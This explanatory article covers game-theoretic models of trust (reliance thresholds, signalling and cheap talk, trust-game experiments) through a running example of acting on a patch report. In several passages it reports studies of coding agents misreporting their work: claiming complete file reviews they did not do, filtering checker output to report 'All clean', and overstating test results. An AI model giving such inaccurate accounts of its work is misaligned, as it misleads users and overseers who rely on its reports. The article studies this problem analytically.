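# Game-theoretic models of trust between autonomous agents: when one agent should act on another's message

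## Acting on a report as a decision under uncertainty

Game-theoretic models of trust describe how an agent decides whether to rely on another agent whose knowledge, aims or conduct it cannot fully observe. The agents can be people, firms, animals or computer programs, so long as each chooses among actions and does better under some outcomes than others. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, traces the formal study of such situations to two ideas from the 1970s, Michael Spence's account of why employers pay attention to education and Amotz Zahavi's account of how animals show their fitness. In the basic case, a sender has some information and sends a message, and a receiver reads the message and picks an action.

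Suppose the receiver maintains a piece of software, and another agent tells it that a new patch passed its tests. The receiver gains 10 if it installs a good patch, loses 40 if it installs a bad one, and gets 0 if it doesn't install the patch. The loss might come from the service going down and somebody having to undo the damage. Before reading the message, the receiver believed the patch was good with probability 0.6.

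Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for a developer, usually end a job with a written report of what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of these reports with records of the agents' actions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

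### The reliance threshold

Write p for the probability, once the receiver has read the message, that the patch is good. Installing it is then worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to 50p − 40. That is positive only when p is above 0.8. In general, the lowest probability at which acting beats ignoring is

p* = loss / (gain + loss) = 40 / 50 = 0.8.

This is the reliance threshold. Theorists of medical decision-making use the same formula to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though it is not widely used in clinical practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is 10 and H is 40, the threshold is again 0.8. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001)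 describes a 1990 rule from the social theorist Coleman that gives the same threshold. Under this rule, one agent trusts another when p/(1 − p) exceeds the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two stakes, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. If the loss from a bad patch rises from 40 to 90 while the gain from a good one stays at 10, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With the original loss of 40 and a prior probability of 0.6 that the patch is good, installing it would lose 10 on average, so a receiver with no message does not install it.

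The example so far gives the receiver two options, but it often has a third, which is to check the report first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) also allowed the doctor to order a test, and found two thresholds for the probability of disease. Between them, testing is better than either treating or withholding treatment. A receiver that could spend time rerunning the tests would have a similar middle range in which rerunning them is the best choice.

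### How far the message has to move the belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In this form the rule is

odds after the message = odds before × (probability of the message if the patch is good ÷ probability of the message if the patch is bad).

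The prior odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, so the ratio in brackets, the likelihood ratio, must be at least 4/1.5, or about 2.67. The receiver should therefore install the patch only if "passed" is at least 2.67 times as likely to arrive when the patch is good as when it is bad. If the sender reports "passed" for every good patch, this condition holds only if it reports "passed" for no more than three in eight bad patches.

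Results from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, illustrate how demanding that is. They asked agents built on twelve language models to review sets of files, and checked from the logs whether each agent had seen at least some of every file. The agent had done so in 366 of 1,140 runs, but it explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of the other 774. If we generously assume that every agent that covered all the files also claimed to have done so, the claim was about 1.9 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one, and it was true 47% of the time. At the stakes of the patch example, a receiver should not act on such a claim.

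Pooling hides large differences between models, though. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 42 of 57. Grok-4.6 more often left the gap unmentioned. On the same generous assumption, the likelihood ratio is about 10 for Grok-4.6 and 1.4 for Qwen3.8-27B. These rates come from file reviews in five constructed scenarios and may not carry over to patches, but they show that the same statement can be strong evidence from one sender and very weak evidence from another.

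### Two kinds of sender

The likelihood ratio therefore depends on who is reporting. Suppose there are two kinds of sender. A truthful sender reports "passed" only when the patch is good. A strategic sender reports whatever serves its own payoff, and here it profits from every installation, so it always reports "passed". Let h be the probability that the sender is truthful. Assuming that some senders always tell the truth is a simplification, but Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, also study a game in which the sender may be "nonstrategic" in this sense.

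When the patch is good, both kinds of sender report "passed", so the message arrives with probability 1. When it is bad, only the strategic kind reports "passed", so the message arrives with probability 1 − h. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/(1 − h), which reaches 2.67 when h is 0.625. With h at 0.5, "passed" raises the receiver's belief that the patch is good from 0.6 to 0.75, and installing still loses 2.5 on average. With h at 0.9, the belief rises to about 0.94 and installing gains almost 7 on average. If installing a bad patch loses 90, h has to be at least 0.83. The receiver can believe "failed" at any value of h, because only a truthful sender with a bad patch reports it.

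### Dishonesty and error

So far every false report has been a lie, but a sender can also be mistaken. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, a philosophical essay on learning from what others tell us, divides a speaker's trustworthiness about a particular statement into sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent on the matter if what it sincerely asserts would be true.

The example can also account for the sender's competence. Suppose a truthful sender's tests pass every good patch but also pass a bad one with probability e. The probability that a bad patch is reported as "passed" becomes 1 − h(1 − e), and the condition for acting on the report becomes h(1 − e) ≥ 0.625. If the tests miss one bad patch in five, h must be at least 0.78. If they miss more than three in eight, the receiver should ignore the report even if it knows the sender is honest.

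For this one decision, the receiver cares only about the product h(1 − e), and a unit of dishonesty does the same damage as a unit of error. Dishonesty calls for penalties and error for better tests, and neither remedy helps with the other problem. Fricker thinks human listeners can often hear insincerity in a speaker's manner, whereas spotting an honest mistake usually takes some prior knowledge of the speaker's abilities. A program's written report has no tone of voice, so the receiver starts with less evidence of either problem.

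With language models, it can be hard to distinguish lying from inaccuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, defines lying as stating something one believes false with the intention that the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as believing something false. Applying this definition requires knowing what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and that honesty has no working definition where they cannot. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a final response as an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it, regardless of intent.

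The cases that Yang and colleagues describe show why that is sensible. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, the test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging. It hung on the next try. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had run, and reported "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error. Among 339 misreports that agents had admitted when users challenged them, 21 misstated the outcome of a check, and 56 treated a real edit, operation or intermediate check as proof of something it did not establish. The plugin agent's report was poor evidence whether or not the agent was lying. The case also shows that the patch example is simplified, because it treats "passed its tests" and "is good" as the same thing. A sender can accurately report that a bad patch passed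 its tests, so e in the model has to account for that possibility too.

### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean several things that the theory must distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party, and either can exist without the other. Game theorists treat trust as a choice. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes it as "voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another agent". In the patch example, the receiver trusts the sender when it installs the patch on the strength of the report. The sender's trustworthiness consists of its honesty and competence. Credibility is a property of a message in a particular game. The message "passed" is credible if the receiver, knowing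 what this sender stands to gain, has good reason to believe it. The same sender's report can be credible for a patch it must maintain afterwards but not for one that earns it a bonus on delivery.

Some writers find this account of trust too simple. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that the trusting agent needs a theory of the other's mind. Philosophers add that a theory based only on risk cannot distinguish trust from mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, which can disappoint but not betray. This second objection matters for understanding friendship, but less for the patch, where the loss is 40 whether or not anyone feels betrayed. The first objection is stronger because a probability alone leaves out why the sender sent the message, and the rest of the game-theoretic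 apparatus exists largely to model those reasons.

### Types, strategies and equilibrium

In the standard model, as Sobel presents it, a player's type is whatever is fixed about it but hidden from the others. Here the sender's type has two parts: whether its patch is good, and whether it is truthful or strategic. A strategy is a complete rule of conduct. The sender's strategy assigns a message to each type, possibly at random, and the receiver's assigns an action to each message. A belief is the probability the receiver gives each type after reading a message, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

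belief in type t after message s = (prior of t × probability that t sends s) ÷ (the same product summed over all types).

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the beliefs are consistent with the sender's actual strategy. If no type of sender ever sends a particular message, the formula for the receiver's belief divides zero by zero, and the theory needs another way to set that belief.

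Three forms of equilibrium recur in this subject. The table shows what each would look like if the sender were certainly strategic and only the patch's quality were hidden.

| Form | What the sender does | Belief that the patch is good after "passed" | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Sends "passed" for a good patch, "failed" for a bad one | 1 | Installs after "passed" only |
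| Pooling | Sends "passed" for every patch | 0.6 | Never installs |
| Babbling | Tosses a coin to choose the message | 0.6 | Never installs |

The sender's payoff determines which rows are possible. If the sender profits from every installation, the separating row is not an equilibrium, because a sender with a bad patch would do better to send "passed". If it gains from good installations and suffers from bad ones, the separating and babbling rows are both equilibria. Babbling is an equilibrium because a sender whose messages are ignored has no reason to make them informative, so the receiver has no reason to read them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that babbling can be an equilibrium even when the two sides want exactly the same thing, though they call the outcome absurd for players who share a language.

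A population can also contain both truthful and strategic senders. A report of "passed" is then informative but not conclusive, so the earlier calculation with h falls between separating and pooling.

### Why h is not enough

A receiver cannot decide whether to act on a report just by estimating h, usually from the sender's record, and comparing it with 0.625. The value of h is only the share of truthful senders, and the decision also depends on what the others do. The formula 1/(1 − h) assumed that strategic senders always report "passed", which followed from their incentives. If a strategic sender is liable for the outages its patches cause, it may report bad patches accurately, in which case the receiver can act on "passed" even when h is zero.

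The sender's incentives also depend on how the receiver uses the message. If receivers have so far filed these reports without acting on them, a strategic sender has had nothing to gain from a false "passed", and an auditor might find that 95% of past reports were true. Once receivers begin installing patches because of the reports, a false report benefits the sender, and the 95% is no longer a guide to whether the next one is true. The medical version of the threshold doesn't have this problem, because a patient's disease does not depend on the probability at which the doctor would treat it. James objects to Coleman's rule because it takes the probability of good conduct as given. In James's alternative model, an agent is more likely to do the work when the principal monitors than when the principal trusts, so the receiver's policy changes the probability that the receiver is trying to estimate.

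Even with the payoffs settled, the same value of h can support opposite outcomes. Suppose h = 0.7, well above the threshold, and a strategic sender profits from every installation. In one equilibrium, the strategic sender always reports "passed" and the receiver installs. In another, the receiver ignores all reports. The strategic sender is then indifferent between messages, so it might send "passed" for bad patches and "failed" for good ones. "Passed" would then raise the receiver's belief that the patch is good only to 0.78, just short of the 0.8 needed to install, so the receiver would be right to ignore it. Such perverse reporting should be rare, but the sender's payoff doesn't rule it out. Farrell and Rabin suggest that people handle such doubts by starting from the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

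## The trust game: what it measures and what it leaves out

A strategic sender decides whether to report accurately based on what it stands to gain, and the receiver has to anticipate this before taking a risk. The trust game is the simplest model of that problem. One player, the trustor, decides whether to put itself at risk, and the other, the trustee, then decides whether to repay or exploit the trustor. In the basic version, neither player sends a message. Economists have mostly used the game to measure how far people trust strangers, and researchers now run it on language models too.

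### The binary game

In 1990 the economist David Kreps described a version of the trust game in which each player has two choices. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the experiments, gives its payoffs. If the trustor declines to trust, both players get $0. If it trusts and the trustee honours that trust, each gets $10. If the trustee abuses it, the trustee gets $15 and the trustor loses $5.

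Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting from the last decision. A trustee that cares only about its own money prefers $15 to $10, so it will abuse trust. The trustor foresees this and doesn't trust, because it prefers $0 to losing $5. Both get nothing, though each could have had $10. Theorists call this pair of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is its best at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

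The argument requires the trustor to be sure that the trustee is selfish. If the trustor thinks some trustees would honour its trust, the reliance threshold applies. The possible gain is $10 and the possible loss is $5, so trusting has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the trustee honours trust is above 5/15, or one in three. The trustee's temptation, here the extra $5 from abusing trust, isn't part of that formula, but it gives the trustor a reason to lower its estimate of the probability. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an earlier experiment by Snijders and Keren in which both the threshold and the temptation influenced people's willingness to trust.

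### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, replaced the yes-or-no choices with amounts of money. Each player starts with $10. The trustor sends a whole number of dollars, s, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns any amount r between 0 and 3s. They finish with

trustor: 10 − s + r

trustee: 10 + 3s − r.

Every dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar, so a selfish trustee sets r to 0. That leaves the trustor with 10 − s, which is highest when s is 0. The two then have $20 between them, instead of the $40 they would have had if the trustor had sent everything. The trustor gains from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives.

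The experimenters tried to remove every other reason to trust. Each pair played once and anonymously, with no contract and no way to punish, and even the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of the 32 trustors still sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent the full $10. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) gives the average return as $4.66, so trustors lost about 50 cents on average. Returns varied widely. Of the 28 trustees who were sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, and about as many returned more than the trustor had sent.

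In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tested whether trustors invested because they had not thought the decision through. They used a questionnaire that prompted participants to reason strategically, and they varied how they presented the information. To their surprise, none of the changes reduced the amount invested.

Berg and colleagues also ran a "social history" version, in which 28 new pairs first read a summary of what the original 32 had done. Trustors sent about the same as before, $5.36, but the average return rose to $6.46, so trustors now made a profit on average. The gain came largely from trustors who sent everything, whose average return rose from $10.20 to $13.17, while the return on $5 stayed just above $7. The overall rise in returns was significant only at the 10% level. The summary described other people's conduct and contained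 nothing about the trustee in the new pair, so the rise was not a reputation effect in the usual sense.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts the human baseline at about 50% of the endowment sent and 37% of the tripled amount returned, so a dollar sent brings back about $1.11. But Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that trustors lost money on average in many experiments, including the first. Trusting a stranger in this game roughly breaks even, and details of the setting can decide whether it pays. Johnson and Mislin found that the multiplier affected how much trustees returned, as did whether they were students and whether they played both roles. They also found that trustors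 sent less to a simulated counterpart.

### Generosity mixed in with trust

A trustor who sends $5 may expect to get more than $5 back, or may just want a stranger to receive $15. Both motives can produce the same transfer in the investment game, so Cox designed two further games to separate them. In one, the trustor makes the same choice but the other player can't return anything, so whatever the trustor sends is a gift. In the other, the experimenter gives each pair the amounts that a pair in the investment game held after the trustor's transfer. The "trustee" can still give money away, but it has no favour to repay because the experimenter set the amounts.

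Cox found that trustors sent $5.97 on average in the investment game. When trustees could not send anything back, trustors sent $3.63 on average, and 19 of 30 sent something. Only the difference of $2.34, about 40% of the $5.97, is evidence of trust. Trustees returned $4.94 in the investment game and gave $2.06 when no trustor had chosen to send them anything. The difference of $2.88 is evidence of reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

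The evidence for reciprocity was weaker from the start. The difference in average returns was significant (p = 0.018), but a rank test gave p = 0.061 and a test of the full distributions found no significant difference. Two later experiments recruited participants online. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) reproduced the result for trust but not for reciprocity, and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among participants in the United States. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that people send money partly because they expect some back. It is much less clear that trustees are repaying trust, since they may only be evening out the two players' incomes. The trustor gets the same amount either way, but the motive matters for predicting what a trustee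 would do in other situations. For example, someone who returns money because the other player is poorer has no similar reason to admit that a test failed.

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that only 36% of the trustors who sent money in the experiment by Ashraf et al. expected to get back more than they had sent. Yet differences in what people expected explained most of the variation in what they sent. The amount sent is therefore evidence about a trustor's beliefs, but not a direct measure of them.

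The amount a trustor sends is even weaker evidence of whether the trustor is trustworthy. In an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan, which the same review describes, 100 people played both roles. Those who sent half their money or more returned 16% as trustees, and those who sent less returned 18%.

### Betrayal aversion

The reliance threshold is the same whether bad luck or another person causes a $2 loss. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested whether people treat the two losses alike. Their participants chose between a sure $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8, and stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about average winnings would say 2/7, or about 0.29.

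When a lottery decided the outcome, the average answer was 0.37. It was 0.32 when the lottery also determined the winnings of a second, passive person. When that second person chose the outcome, and could earn $22 instead of $15 by leaving the trustor with $8, the average rose to 0.54. Nine of the 31 trustees (29%) chose to honour trust, so most trustors were asking for far better odds than they would have got.

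Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra loss a betrayal cost. A threshold of 0.54 would be right if the bad outcome were worth about $4 instead of $8, so by this estimate the betrayal itself felt roughly twice as bad as losing the $2. In the patch example, a receiver that counted being deceived as a further loss of 10 would raise its threshold from 0.8 to 0.83. If the people it works for don't share its dislike of being deceived, it would sometimes reject reports worth acting on.

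The finding has held up in some experiments and not in others. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the opposite in a study that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi discuss. Participants chose between a sure $5 and a risk that paid $10 or nothing. When told that 46% of the trustees would honour trust, slightly over half chose to trust, although the bet loses money on average, while only 29% took a lottery with the same odds. With 80% trustworthy trustees, there was no significant difference between the trust and lottery choices. The results may differ from the earlier finding because people are wary when they name a threshold in the abstract but reluctant to show distrust openly, or because refusing to trust left the trustee with nothing in this version.

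### From money to messages

Yan and colleagues apply the game to advice from AI systems. A user who relies on a recommendation invests money, time or computing power. The return is an accurate answer, and the user loses the investment if the system fails or misleads.

The patch example fits this scheme if the receiver decides in advance whether to install every patch that the sender reports as "passed". With an accurate sender, the receiver installs only the good 60% and gains 6 per patch on average. With a sender that always reports "passed", the receiver installs everything and loses 10 per patch on average. If the sender earns 1 for each installation, it averages 0.6 per patch by reporting accurately and 1 by always reporting "passed". The table compares this game with the two binary games above, with the trustor's payoff first in each pair.

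| Game | No trust | Trust honoured | Trust abused | Threshold for trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | −5, 15 | 0.33 |
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | 10, 10 | 15, 15 | 8, 22 | 0.29 |
| Relying on patch reports | 0, 0 | 6, 0.6 | −10, 1 | 0.625 |

The last threshold is the 0.625 found earlier for h, the probability that the sender is truthful. The backward solution also applies here, so a receiver that knows its sender cares only about installations won't rely on that sender.

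Generosity is a less likely motive here than in the investment game, where money triples as soon as the trustor sends it, and the pair end up richer even if the trustee keeps it all. Relying on a false report leaves the pair worse off, because the receiver loses 10 and the sender gains only 1. A receiver is therefore unlikely to install a doubtful patch just to benefit its author.

The investment game differs from acting on a message in what the trustor learns afterwards. In the game, the trustor sees how much money comes back and knows exactly how the trustee behaved. A receiver that installs a patch and sees no outage doesn't know that the report was true, because the fault may surface months later or look like a problem with something else. If it ignores the report, it may never find out. Suppose that 40% of patches are bad, and that only one bad patch in four causes trouble that the receiver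 can trace to it. A sender that reports "passed" for everything will then produce a visible failure in only one installation in ten, and has a 35% chance of producing none in ten installations. This weakens any arrangement in which the receiver plans to stop trusting a sender that misleads it, however many times the two deal with each other.

Even a traced failure is ambiguous, because a false "passed" may come from an honest sender whose tests missed the fault. The trust game has no equivalent of this error rate e. A trustee in the laboratory chooses how much to return, so a low return is a decision. The trustor also has nothing to check before it commits its money, so the game leaves out trust in the sense of reduced monitoring, which is how some theorists define it. Experimenters can add a message by letting the trustee make a promise first, but the promise is about what the trustee will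 do, not whether a patch is good.

### Language models as trustors and trustees

Early studies of language models in trust games, by Xie and colleagues and by Lerman and Dover, found that the models behaved much like people. More recent results vary too much between models to support that generalisation. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games and scored how trustingly each one played. The scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, with the human baseline in between. Behaviour also changed from one version to the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over those of Google's Flash models. A user who has measured how one version behaves should measure again after an upgrade.

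Yan and colleagues measured what models expect of trustees before seeing any evidence. A model reads the results of five investment games and predicts what fraction of the money the next trustee will return. The researchers then simulate five new games in which trustees return that fraction on average, and the model makes a new prediction from those results. Because the model sees only five games at a time, the influence of the starting figures fades, and the predictions settle around the model's prior expectation. The researchers ran 270 such chains of 30 rounds for each of 20 models. The method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model gives its average expectation instead, which fits the prompt better, the chain finds the right mean but understates the spread.

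GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the distribution of human returns, which has a mean of 0.372. Those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each had two separate peaks, so an average would describe them badly. GPT-4.1's expectations also predicted what it would return as the trustee, though only slightly better than the human figures did.

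In a second experiment, the researchers described the trustor to GPT-4.1, and its mean predicted return ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 depending on the description. The break-even point of one third lies inside that range, so the description alone could determine whether the predicted return made trusting profitable. Describing the trustor as warm raised the prediction by 0.161, while describing it as competent but not warm raised it by only 0.017. Giving competence little weight makes sense in a game that takes no skill, but the sender's competence matters as much as its honesty when the message is a test report.

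Cox's question about generosity also applies to models. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on prosocial and antisocial descriptions of AI users. In one test, the other player was described as a user of an AI assistant. After this player had reciprocated in ten exchanges, the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models about $3.70, yet they predicted similar returns of $14.90 and $15.20, respectively. When a random device with a similar record replaced the person, both groups sent about $9. An observer who inferred the antisocial models' expectations from the amount they sent the user would therefore have been wrong.

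Other measures of trust disagree with the trust game and with each other, so they don't settle the matter. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Each model was paired with a copy of itself. The researchers tried to build trust in 24 ways, such as a short friendly chat or an instruction describing the other model as a long-time collaborator. They then gave the trustor an 18-question psychological questionnaire about trust in a partner, investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, or an argument against an answer it would normally give.

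Buyl and colleagues found that scores moved together within each kind of test but not between kinds. If the tests measured one underlying quality, the methods that raised one score should have raised the others. The two persuasion tests had a rank correlation of 0.88, but the questionnaire's "faith" scale and investment at the $1,000 budget had a rank correlation of −0.54. Most of the other correlations between kinds of test were weakly negative. Combining the friendly chat with an instruction to the trustor was generally the most effective method in the persuasion tests and the least effective in the investment games. People's survey answers also match their behaviour unevenly. In a study by Glaeser and colleagues, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, a standard survey question about trusting others did not predict how much people sent but did correlate with how much they returned.

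The persuasion test is the most relevant of these to a receiver of reports because it measures whether a message changes what the model accepts. The challenging argument was identical in every condition, yet on a set of contested yes-or-no questions, three turns of small talk beforehand raised the rate at which models changed their answer by 16 to 18 percentage points. A sender with a bad patch can chat about digital art as easily as one with a good patch, so the chat has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the receiver's belief about the patch.

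## When a costless report of fact is credible

A report that a patch "passed" can be credible if the wrong response to it would hurt the sender as well as the receiver. The sender then has a reason to tell the truth, even though the report commits it to nothing and the receiver often can't check it. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, and some conclude that nobody should believe cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin think this conclusion rests on a verbal confusion, since the receiver's response to the message does affect payoffs.

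### Two versions of a job placement

In Farrell and Rabin's example, the company Rayco must place Sally in one of two jobs. The demanding job suits a person of high ability. The undemanding job suits a person of low ability, since an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. The table gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's for two versions of the example.

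| Sally's ability | Version 1: demanding job | Version 1: undemanding job | Version 2: demanding job | Version 2: undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In version 1, Sally and Rayco both do best when she gets the job that suits her, so she can state her ability and Rayco can believe her. Their payoffs don't have to be equal, as long as both rank the jobs in the same order whatever her ability is.

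In version 2, the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds it hard to monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" whether or not it was true, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Rayco therefore relies on its prior belief and gives her the undemanding job, which earns Rayco 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. This hurts Rayco and a high-ability Sally, who gets 0 instead of 2 because a low-ability Sally would say anything she could say.

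Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true and only then. Both of Sally's possible statements pass this test in version 1. Neither passes in version 2, because a low-ability Sally would also claim high ability and would never want Rayco to know that her ability is low.

A sender that earns 1 whenever the receiver installs one of its patches is in Sally's position in version 2. Suppose instead that the sender gains 1 when the receiver installs a good patch and loses 3 when the receiver installs a bad one, perhaps because the sender has to do some of the repairs. It then wants the receiver to install only good patches, so "passed" is self-signalling. The receiver can rely on the report even though the sender's stakes are much smaller than the receiver's gain of 10 and loss of 40.

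The other extreme is a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2024).

### A sender that wants to exaggerate a little

Most conflicts are milder than that. Suppose the receiver can install the patch on any share of its servers, and the right share depends on how robust the patch is. The sender knows the right share but wants a somewhat wider rollout. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a sender can credibly say.

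In the simplest version of their model, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. Each side wants to keep its loss small:

receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)².

The receiver's best action is ω and the sender's is ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. Both sides know b.

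Exact reports can't be credible here. Suppose b = 0.12 and the true state is 0.50, so the sender wants an action of 0.62. If the receiver takes reports at face value, the sender will report 0.62. If the receiver subtracts 0.12 from every report, the sender will report 0.74, and if the receiver subtracts more, the sender will exaggerate more.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem itself was correct.) The intervals follow from two conditions. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. A receiver that learns only that the state is between t_(j−1) and t_j does best to choose the midpoint,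 a_j. The second condition concerns a sender whose state is exactly on a boundary. It must be indifferent between the actions on either side, because if it preferred one of them, senders just across the boundary would prefer it too and would misreport. Its favourite action, t_j + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

t_j + b = (a_j + a_(j+1)) / 2.

Writing each action as the midpoint of its interval and rearranging gives

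t_(j+1) − t_j = (t_j − t_(j−1)) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length L and there are N of them, the lengths add up to 1 when

NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12 the formula gives 1.60, which rounds up to 2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the sender can say "low" for states from 0 to 0.26 and "high" for states from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63. A sender whose state is exactly 0.26 would like the receiver to choose 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

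| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last row is babbling. At that bias, the receiver chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says.

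### Why a vague report can be believed

With only two possible messages, the sender can't exaggerate by exactly the amount it wants. If the true state is 0.20 and b is 0.12, the sender would like an action of 0.32. Saying "high" would produce an action of 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, while truthfully saying "low" produces 0.13, which is only 0.19 too low, so the sender tells the truth. The upper intervals are longer for the same reason, since a long interval has a high midpoint, which makes it unattractive to senders whose state is just below it.

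Both sides do worse with vague reports than they would with exact ones. At b = 0.12, the sender's average loss is about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. If it always reported the exact state and the receiver believed it, its loss would be only 0.014, and the receiver's would be zero. Before seeing the state, the sender would therefore prefer to commit to exact reports. But it can't commit through cheap talk, and once it has seen the state, it would rather exaggerate.

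A similar argument applies when the receiver has only two options. Suppose the sender knows only the probability that the patch is good. The receiver considers every probability from 0.2 to 1 equally likely, so the average is the usual 0.6. The receiver wants to install if the probability is above 0.8. The sender gains 10 from a good installation but loses only 20 from a bad one, so it wants the patch installed if the probability is above 0.67.

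This sender can't credibly report the probability itself, because at 0.7 it would claim 0.9. It can credibly say "install", which it will do whenever the probability is above 0.67. The average probability in those cases is 0.83, so the receiver gains about 1.7 on average by following the advice. If the sender lost only 10 from a bad patch, it would say "install" at anything above 0.5. The average would then be 0.75, and the receiver should ignore the advice. The advice is worth following only if the sender would lose more than 15 from a bad patch, which is still less than half of what the receiver would lose.

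### Babbling and shared language

These calculations give the most that a sender can credibly convey, but the sender may convey less. At b = 0.04 there are equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals. The one-interval equilibrium is babbling, which exists at every bias. Before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. This shared preference is a reason to hope they play that equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how they would coordinate on it.

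In other signalling games, theorists rule out implausible equilibria by asking what the receiver should infer from a message it didn't expect. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) explains why this fails when messages are costless. The receiver can always interpret an unexpected message the same way as an expected one, and then no sender gains by sending it.

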